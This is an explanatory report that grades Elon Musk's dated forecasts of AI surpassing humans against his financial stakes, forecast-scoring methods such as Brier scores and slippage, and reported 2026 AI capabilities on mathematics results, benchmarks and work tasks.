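# Elon Musk's public statements on AI, the value of AI-linked companies, and the technical record

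## Who is speaking, and how can a forecast about AI be checked?

Elon Musk is the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket maker SpaceX, which has owned the artificial intelligence (AI) company xAI since February 2026. For more than a decade, he has publicly predicted when AI will overtake people and how likely it is to destroy them. Investors in both companies are betting partly on AI products that do not exist yet, so these forecasts reach people with a financial stake in whether they come true. Judging the forecasts requires some knowledge of Musk's own position and a method of grading predictions that is the same for every speaker.

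### Musk's positions in AI

Musk co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT, in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He has been chief executive of SpaceX since May 2002 and of Tesla since October 2008, according to Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, a spring 2026 amendment to its annual report. In March 2023 he also became chief executive of xAI, a new company that competes with OpenAI and makes the chatbot Grok.

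Two mergers then joined three of Musk's companies. xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. The xAI deal valued the enlarged SpaceX at $1.25 trillion, according to *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals* (Lipschultz and Ludlow, 2026). Musk controlled both companies in each merger, and none of the three was publicly traded at the time.

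That changed on 12 June 2026, when SpaceX shares began trading after an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The IPO raised $85.7 billion. Tesla and SpaceX may also merge. Committees from both companies are working on an all-stock deal, and *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom* (Sriram and Roy, 2026) values the combined company at about $3.5 trillion. The companies had not settled terms when Tesla's shareholders met on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

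### What Musk owns

Figures like these are market capitalisations, the stock market's valuation of a company, calculated by multiplying the share price by the number of shares. SpaceX offered its shares at $135, and trading opened about 11% higher, near $150. With roughly 13.1 billion shares, that gave the company a market value of $1.96 trillion, the figure reported in WTOP News' *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (2026). Only 4.2% of the shares were open to trading at the start, according to PitchBook's analyst note *Q2 2026 SpaceX Update* (2026). The price buyers paid for those shares was used to value all the rest, including Musk's.

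Reuters reported from a regulatory filing that Musk held 48.4% of SpaceX on 30 June 2026. He also held more than 82% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The 48.4% overstates what he already has. Trusts that he controls hold about 4.77 billion shares, or about 36% of the total after the IPO, based on the share counts in the prospectus. The rest of his stake consists of 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he can already vote but keeps only if SpaceX reaches certain goals, and options on 350 million shares. "A bunch of it only vests on extremely crazy good outcomes for SpaceX," Musk wrote in an August post quoted in *Elon Musk's SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026).

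One award, of a billion shares, vests in 15 steps as SpaceX's market capitalisation climbs from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, but no step counts until a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars. The other, of about 302 million shares, has 12 steps between $1.065 trillion and $6.565 trillion, and also requires data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Investor enthusiasm could lift SpaceX's market value to these levels, but the awards also depend on the colony and the data centres being built.

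Musk's stake in Tesla is 20.3%, counting options but excluding 423.7 million restricted shares from a 2025 pay award. That award could give him up to 12% of Tesla's voting shares over ten years. Both of the main firms that advise shareholders on how to vote opposed it, but shareholders approved it with over 75% of the shares voted, according to the pay consultancy Meridian (2025). Its conditions include a million robotaxis and a million robots in use, according to a press article that Tesla filed with the regulator in September 2025. Both are AI products, so Musk's pay at Tesla depends in part on whether his own forecasts come true.

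The shares Musk already holds do not depend on milestones. Each $1 change in SpaceX's share price changes his wealth by about $4.8 billion. *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) puts his wealth at $1.32 trillion on 16 June, $957 billion eight days later, $683.6 billion at the start of August and $1.04 trillion in early October. On 5 October, SpaceX rose nearly 8%, which added more than $60 billion to his wealth. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley called the stock cheap that day, pointing to future AI products, the Starship rocket and new contracts to rent out computing power.

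AI was therefore one of several reasons to buy, and these totals do not isolate the effect of any particular forecast. The gains are also on paper for now. PitchBook expects the restrictions on selling Musk's stake to lift around 13 June 2027. Even so, Musk's wealth rises and falls with what investors expect of AI from his companies. That is a good reason to check his forecasts carefully, but it does not make them wrong, and many people who run rival AI companies also have financial stakes.

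### The terms of the forecasts

Most of the forecasts concern one of two levels of ability. The first, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do about any intellectual task a person can. Some speakers set the standard at an average adult and others at the best specialist in each field, and only some include physical work. Two people can therefore agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. It is fairest to judge each forecast by its speaker's own definition, where the speaker gave one.

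Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. Musk often uses the word to mean AI more capable than all people combined. A date for that cannot be compared directly with someone else's date for AGI, which requires much less capability.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a specified ability. A catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Neither implies the other, so someone can expect superintelligence within a few years and still think it almost certainly safe.

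### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast that anyone can check has four parts: an event, a date, a probability and a test agreed in advance. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a named professional examination by 31 December 2027, under the same rules as human candidates and judged by the examiners' published mark.

A forecast without a date can never fail, because the event may always come later. Without a probability, nobody can tell a firm prediction from a hunch. Speakers most often leave out the test for whether the event has happened, which is the most important of the three in AI. To test whether an AI is "smarter than a person", somebody has to choose the tasks, the people for comparison and the judge. If they choose after the fact, an admirer can pick tasks that AI does well, a critic can pick tasks that it does badly, and both can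 conclude that they were right.

Once a forecast has all four parts, the usual way to grade it is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A speaker who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it doesn't happen. A speaker who says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not it happens.

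| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Squaring the gap penalises confident errors heavily. Raising a forecast from 50% to 90% can improve the score by at most 0.24 but can worsen it by 0.56. If an event has a chance q of happening and the speaker states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The speaker can change only (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q, so the best policy is to state the probability one believes.

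The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. If a speaker makes ten forecasts at 90% each and six come true, the average is 0.33. That is worse than the 0.25 anybody could get by saying 50% every time, even though the speaker was right more often than not. Luck can greatly affect the average when there are only a few forecasts, and ten statements about the same event are closer to one forecast than to ten.

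Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are hard to score this way. Most have no date, and if the catastrophe happened, there might be nobody left to grade them. If a stated period passes safely, a speaker who said 20% scores 0.04 and one who said 5% scores 0.0025. Both scores look excellent, and a single safe outcome does little to show who understood the danger better. Readers have to judge such estimates mainly by the arguments and evidence behind them.

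### Vague wording and missed dates

Public figures seldom speak in percentages. Someone who says in March 2026 that AI will "probably" reach some level "next year" may mean within twelve months or by the end of 2027, a difference of nine months. "Probably" could mean 60% or 90%. If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.36 at 60% and 0.81 at 90%. Both are worse than 0.25, so the miss counts against the speaker, but it is unclear how heavily. The forecast can therefore be graded only roughly, which still has some use. "Could" and "might" are vaguer still. They rule out almost nothing, so a speaker who uses them earns little credit if the event occurs.

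A missed date is also weaker evidence about the direction of a technology than it seems. Suppose a speaker believes that AI's ability on some measure doubles every year and that AI will match people once it is eight times better than today. The speaker would then forecast a match in three years. If matching people really requires a sixteenfold gain, the forecast fails even though ability doubles every year as the speaker said, and the event arrives one year late. The forecast also fails if ability doubles only every two years, but then progress is half as fast as the speaker thought. The missed date alone can't distinguish these two cases, but measurements along the way can, because after three years AI is eight times better in the first case and not quite three times better in the second.

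PitchBook tracked 51 of SpaceX's commitments and found that the company eventually delivered 66% of them but only 17% on time, with an average delay of 2.2 years. A listener who gave every deadline a 90% chance of being met would have an average Brier score of about 0.67, much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time. Giving every commitment a 90% chance of being delivered eventually would have scored about 0.28, still slightly worse than 0.25, even though that forecast has no deadline to miss. This record is also weak evidence about AGI, because SpaceX knew roughly what it had to build when it promised a rocket, whereas nobody can be sure what AGI still requires.

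A speaker who is right to be 90% confident in each forecast will still be wrong one time in ten, so a single failure is weak evidence of overconfidence. Three failures in a row on unrelated questions are much stronger evidence, because such a speaker would have them only once in a thousand tries. Three failures about the same event are weaker evidence than three unrelated ones, because one mistaken belief may have caused them all.

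For a series like that, the useful measure is slippage, which is how much later the forecast date moves between statements, relative to the time between them. Suppose a speaker says in 2020 that an event will come in 2025. If the speaker says in 2023 that it will come in 2026, the date has moved one year in three, and the event is now three years away instead of five. If the speaker instead says 2028, the date has moved three years in three, and the event is still five years away.

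## When has Musk said AI will surpass people, and how have the dates moved?

Musk has given dates for when AI will be smarter than any single person, which is how he usually defines AGI, and for when it will be smarter than all people combined. He distinguished these two milestones in a November 2023 interview with Andrew Ross Sorkin of The New York Times (transcript in Rev, 2023). He said that an AI smarter than the smartest person might still fall short of all people together, especially as people have computers to help them, and he called surpassing everyone combined "a higher bar".

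Some of his forecasts fit neither milestone, so the table gives each forecast in its own terms, along with its deadline.

| Date | Where Musk said it | What he forecast | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2014 | Comment on the website Edge | Risk of something "seriously dangerous" within five years, ten at most | Nov 2019 to Nov 2024 |
| June 2017 | Post on Twitter | AI better than people at everything | 2030 to 2040 |
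| July 2020 | New York Times interview | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | July 2025 |
| May 2022 | Post on Twitter | AGI | 2029 |
| 2023 | Public remarks | Superintelligence in five or six years | 2028 or 2029 |
| Nov 2023 | Sorkin interview | Smarter than the smartest person in under three years | Nov 2026 |
| Mar 2024 | Post on X | Smarter than any one person "next year" | End of 2025 |
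| | | Smarter than all people combined | 2029 |
| Apr 2024 | Interview with Nicolai Tangen | Smarter than any one person around the end of 2025, or within two years | Dec 2025 to Apr 2026 |
| | | Smarter than all people combined within five years | Apr 2029 |
| Oct 2025 | Remark about Grok 5 | 10% chance that this model is the first AGI | No date |
| Dec 2025 | Remark about xAI | AGI possible as early as 2026 | No deadline |
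| Jan 2026 | *Moonshots* podcast | AGI in 2026 | End of 2026 |
| | | Smarter than all people combined | 2030 |
| Jan 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | Smarter than any one person by the end of 2026 or 2027 | End of 2026 or 2027 |
| | | Smarter than all people combined | 2030 or 2031 |
| Mar 2026 | Reply on X | AI surpasses human intelligence in about three years | Mar 2029 |
| June 2026 | Public remarks | Four or five years | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 |
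| July 2026 | The Economist interview | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence in about five years | Mid-2031 |
| Nov 2026 | Post on X | Superintelligence "has arrived" | Already true, by his account |

### The early forecasts

In his 2014 comment, Musk warned of danger from AI but gave no date for it overtaking people. He wrote that progress beyond "narrow AI", or AI built for a single kind of task, was close to exponential, and that people without exposure to groups like the London laboratory DeepMind had no idea how fast it was. The comment soon disappeared from the site, but Musk's spokespeople confirmed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*.

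It is unclear what would have counted as "seriously dangerous". The opening post of *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, an online discussion at the time, noted that the phrase could cover anything from a repeat of the 2010 stock market "flash crash" to the end of the world. One reader thought that software eliminating a tenth of all jobs would be enough. Musk had also forecast only a risk, and a risk can be real even if nothing happens. Business Insider nevertheless published the comment in *ELON MUSK* under a headline saying that killer robots would be here within five years.

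Musk's 2017 post is easier to interpret. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a survey of machine learning researchers. More than 350 took part, and together they gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people in all tasks within 45 years, or by about 2060, according to Teslarati's *Musk predicts AI will be better than humans at everything in 2030*. Musk replied that 2030 to 2040 was more likely, because "2060 would be a linear extrapolation, but progress is exponential". If each year's gain is larger than the last, extending recent progress in a straight line will give too late a date, but Musk did not show that the researchers had reasoned this way.

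Fox News reported that Musk expected AI to beat people at just about everything "by 2030". He had actually given a range of 2030 to 2040, so his forecast can't be proved wrong until the end of 2040.

### Smarter than any one person

By July 2020 Musk expected much faster progress, telling The New York Times that AI "vastly smarter than humans" was less than five years away. Cuthbertson (2020), in *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'*, called this a significant revision of earlier estimates. Musk did not say whether he meant smarter than any one human or all of them, but the Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk* (2020) took him to mean any human. Musk added that such AI did not have to mean disaster by then, only that things would "get unstable or weird".

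Less than two years later, in May 2022, Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong about* (2022), the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took AGI to mean AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence. That is a lower standard than "vastly smarter", yet Musk's new date was about four years later. Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet $500,000 against the forecast, which would have forced both sides to agree on a test. Musk had not responded when The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) appeared.

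Musk came closest to offering a test in his November 2023 interview with Sorkin. He described an AI that could write a novel as good as J.K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology, and said it was less than three years away. It is unclear whether one of these would be enough, or who would judge the novel's quality.

Four months later he shortened the forecast again. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had said on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI would match any person by 2029, as FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* reported. Musk replied that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", according to the news site Inquirer's article *Elon Musk* (2024).

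In April 2024, Musk gave Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, two slightly different predictions in one interview. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes him as expecting AI smarter than any one human "around the end of next year". HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024) quotes him as defining AGI as "smarter than the smartest human" and expecting it "probably next year, within two years". The first prediction was for around December 2025, while the second extended to April 2026.

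Musk also said the timeline would hold if there was enough electricity and hardware, according to Newser's *Elon Musk Offers a Chilling Prediction on AI's Smarts*. He did not say how much would be enough, which would make it easy to blame a missed date on shortages. Quartz reported that Marcus offered another bet, this time of $1 million, and that a second chief executive offered $10 million. Marcus also pointed out that computers had been "smarter" than people in some ways for decades, so Musk needed to define his terms.

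In October 2025, Musk gave Grok 5, a planned xAI model, a 10% chance of becoming the first AGI. This is the only forecast in the table with a numerical probability, but it covers a single model and doesn't show how likely he thought it was that any company would reach AGI. In December he said that xAI could reach AGI as early as 2026. Molla's *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI* reports both remarks, along with a March 2026 post in which Musk said, without giving a date, that Tesla would be among the first companies to do so.

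Musk's statements in January 2026 were firmer. Fortune reported that he said on the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* that AGI would arrive that year. At Davos later that month, he gave the end of 2027 as the latest date.

### Smarter than everyone combined

Musk's dates for the higher milestone begin in 2023, when he said superintelligence was five or six years away, according to Entrepreneur. In a March 2024 post, he predicted AI smarter than all humans combined by 2029, and he told Tangen it would take five years. By January 2026 he was "confident" of 2030, then said 2030 or 2031 at Davos. In June he said four or five years, which gives about the same date.

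On the podcast, Musk said he expected such speed because he thought AI models could hold about a hundred times more intelligence in a file of the same size, even on present computers, and that better computers and bigger budgets would add to this. He put the overall improvement at about tenfold a year, which would amount to 100,000-fold over five years. At that rate, a target a hundred times harder than he first thought would explain his two-year delay, but so would slower growth. Musk did not say how to measure the intelligence of a model or of humanity.

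Musk's latest dated forecast comes from an interview with The Economist on 23 July 2026. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in around five years, which he called his "guess". By then, he said, AI would do everything better than people, "apart from being human perhaps". He was less sure than in January, when he had said "confident" and given an earlier date. The new forecast is close to the one he made in 2017, and mid-2031 falls within the 2030 to 2040 range he gave then.

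### What the reports changed

Two reports of that interview altered the forecast. Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, left "the sum of" out of the headline, so the headline could refer to either milestone. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) wrote that "AI compute" would exceed all human intelligence. Compute is the number of calculations that computers can do, and it can grow just because companies buy more chips. A data centre could have more compute than all human brains combined and still run software that cannot do a competent accountant's job. Comparing the two also requires an estimate of how many calculations a second one brain equals. If compute grew tenfold a year, changing that estimate by a factor of ten would move the date by a year. According to the transcript, Musk said "intelligence", so this interview alone does not justify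 attributing a forecast about compute to him.

The Tangen interview caused a different confusion, over what Musk had earlier forecast for 2029. Newser and The News International's *Elon Musk worried about superhuman AI take over?* both cited The Guardian as saying that he had sharply tightened that forecast, but Newser said it was for full AGI and The News International said it was for superintelligence. Musk had brought the date forward by about three years if the forecast was for AGI, but had hardly changed it if superintelligence meant AI smarter than everyone combined, which he still expected within five years. He had predicted AGI by 2029 in 2022, and in March 2024 he predicted AI smarter than everyone combined by the same year.

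One statement is too vague to assign to either milestone. In March 2026, replying to a video that claimed humanity had three years left, Musk said about three years sounded right for AI to surpass human intelligence. Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026) presented this as consistent with AGI in 2026. But if he meant any one person, he had added one or two years to his January forecasts. If he meant everyone combined, he had brought that date forward to early 2029, and by July he had moved it back to 2031.

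On 22 November 2026 Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," in reply to Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player. The singularity is a supposed point after which AI improves itself so quickly that people cannot foresee the results. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum post that draws on a Ticker News report, also describes a second post that day in which Musk used the same welcome for a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software. A safer car would not show that AI had surpassed anyone's general intelligence, so he may have been using "singularity" loosely.

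If "super intelligence" meant intelligence greater than that of all people combined, Musk was announcing something he had said four months earlier was five years away. He gave no test that would show which meaning he intended. In December he again said that people were "in the singularity", but he also said that only "superintelligence robots" could prevent "total societal collapse" in the United States (Welch, 2026, *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'*). The two claims are compatible if the software exists but the robots do not.

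### How far the dates slipped

In the table below, a slippage of 0 means Musk kept to the original date, and 1 means the event stayed as far away as before. The calculation works only for statements about the same milestone, which rules out the forecasts of 2014, 2020 and March 2026.

| Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Months between | Months moved | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
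| Everyone combined | Mar 2024: 2029 | July 2026: mid-2031 | 28 | 24 | 0.9 |
| Everyone combined | Apr 2024: five years | July 2026: five years | 27 | 27 | 1.0 |
| Any one person | Apr 2024: end of 2025 | Jan 2026: end of 2026 | 21 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Any one person | Apr 2024: end of 2025 | Jan 2026: end of 2027 | 21 | 24 | 1.1 |
| Any one person | Nov 2023: Nov 2026 | Jan 2026: end of 2026 | 26 | 1 | 0.04 |

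Musk's date for AI smarter than everyone combined slipped almost as fast as time passed. The first row treats "2029" as the middle of that year. Counting from the start of 2029 gives 1.1 months of slippage per month elapsed, and counting from the end gives 0.6. Using the April 2024 interview instead avoids this problem because Musk said five years both then and in July 2026. If the date kept slipping by 24 months in every 28, the five years remaining in July 2026 would take 35 years to pass. This estimate rests on two loose statements, and one more forecast could change it a great deal.

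How far Musk's date for AI surpassing any one person has moved depends heavily on the starting point. The date slipped by one or two years in the 21 months after April 2024, but it ended up close to the one he gave in the Sorkin interview in November 2023, because he brought it forward in early 2024 and then put it back. Over a longer period, his expectations became more ambitious. In 2017 he thought AI would outdo people at everything between 2030 and 2040, and by 2026 he expected it to surpass all people combined near the start of that range.

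### Which forecasts have fallen due

By early December 2026, the deadlines had passed for the 2014 warning, the 2020 forecast, the Sorkin forecast and both 2024 forecasts of AI smarter than any one person. Musk's later statements count against some of these. He had said AI smarter than any person would probably arrive by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he still placed it in the future, so by his account it had not arrived on time. By the same account, AI "vastly smarter than humans" had not arrived by July 2025. In a March 2026 post about Tesla, he also treated AGI as still to come, a month before the two years he gave Tangen ran out.

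The Sorkin forecast is harder to judge. It fell due on 29 November 2026, a week after Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, so he could claim he was right. Whether he was depends on what AI systems can do, including whether they have discovered new physics or written a novel as good as Rowling's.

Musk's *Moonshots* forecast of AGI in 2026 expires on 31 December, though his Davos answer allows another year. His 2022 forecast of AGI by 2029 is still open, as are all his forecasts of AI smarter than all people combined. The earliest of those, from 2023, is not due until 2028.

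## Can AI now do what those forecasts described?

AI now outperforms the best people in some fields, most clearly in mathematics, but it does not yet match them in every field and cannot do every job that people do at a computer. Whether Musk's dates for AGI were right depends on which of these abilities "smarter than the smartest human" requires, and the phrase is ambiguous. The smartest person alive is the best in the world at one or two things and ordinary at most others, so an AI could beat any one person on a broad exam and still lose to a specialist in each subject.

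The table shows grades for three possible meanings of the forecasts at two dates. Musk's 2024 forecasts were for AI smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, and his *Moonshots* forecast was for AGI by the end of 2026.

| Meaning of "smarter than any human" | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best people in some fields | Only at narrow tasks, such as chess | Yes, in solving mathematical problems |
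| Better than the best people in every intellectual field | No | No |
| Able to do any computer job to a professional's standard | No, by a very wide margin | No, though it can do a sizeable share of the work |

### Better than the best people in some fields

If this standard is taken literally, computers met it by 1997, when a chess machine beat the world champion. The standard is a more useful test in a field broad enough to fill a career, such as research mathematics.

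By the end of 2025, AI had not reached the forecast level in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solutions to 23, equalled them on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it could work in many areas at once.

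Progress in 2026 was much faster. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem resolved by a language model. Between then and October, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October.

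A third, the Riemann hypothesis, followed on 20 November. Proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, it amounts to a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Three months earlier, a research version of Claude had failed to solve the problem but improved a known result about it, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

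The proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. People may also have been close to a proof without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared his own work on the problem with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still checking his 900-page draft.

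Two other results, both refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, depended less on human guidance. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. It held that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI published a refutation with a Lean proof on 26 October, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Ten days earlier, an internal Claude model had found the core of another refutation with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In that paper's algorithm, the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. It is still unknown whether any method solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, which is the P versus NP question.

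On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about linear operators, which are rules that stretch and turn the vectors in a space. The question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space must map some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. An internal Claude model found a counterexample, so the answer is no. A formal version of the proof passed computer checks, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

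Outside mathematics, AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). But the win does not show that AI is better than the best human forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025.

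AI therefore passes this test in mathematics, at least for problems people have already posed. Developing new theories is a different skill. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require new mathematics. Williams reports that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains any.

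### Better than the best people in every field

AI fails this test if specialists still beat it in even one field. Broad examinations make it look close to passing. Specialists in many subjects wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, each of which has a definite answer. Its makers left out questions that the leading models of the time could answer, so the first scores were low partly by design. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026.

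Probably no one person could score that high, because nobody is an expert in so many subjects. But a high overall score doesn't mean that AI beats the leading specialist in each subject. The exam also covers only questions with known answers, so it doesn't test the ability to choose what to research next.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested judgment of that kind in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff may prefer designs that resemble their own, but that is unlikely to explain why they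 rejected every one.

This unevenness comes partly from how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, which is easy for a proof or a program and hard for a research plan. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, although the data from before reasoning models covers only about a year. Recent training has not focused on that setup.

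Different models also lead in different fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A forecast about "AI" could perhaps count the best model in each field, but a single AI smarter than any person would have to outperform people in every field by itself.

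### Able to do any job done at a computer

This standard is lower in that employers seldom need the best person in the world, but higher in that a job includes unclear instructions, awkward files and decisions that no exam covers.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's, and the score is the share of projects that pass. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Poor quality affected 45.6% of the failures, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. In Anthropic's November 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about 16 times the best score 13 months earlier, but it still failed nearly three in five projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

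Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own employees' work. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded each result against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models met 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

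The mistakes show why scoring two-thirds on a rubric doesn't mean a model can do two-thirds of the job. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who didn't already know how to run the experiment might have believed that finding.

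The test is also slightly harder than it looks, because its average leaves out a basic chart-making task that Epoch dropped because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

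OpenAI has measured how well agents do its own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI's November report under the same title estimated that the share of research tasks agents finished unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. With those success rates, a company could not hand over a whole job to agents, though it might save a great deal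 of time on parts of it.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's best-known measure estimates the length of task that AI can handle. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve for each agent, which has roughly this form:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. The horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of ten hours or less.

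At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent, since going from 4 hours and 50 minutes to 40 hours takes about three doublings, or 11 months at that pace.

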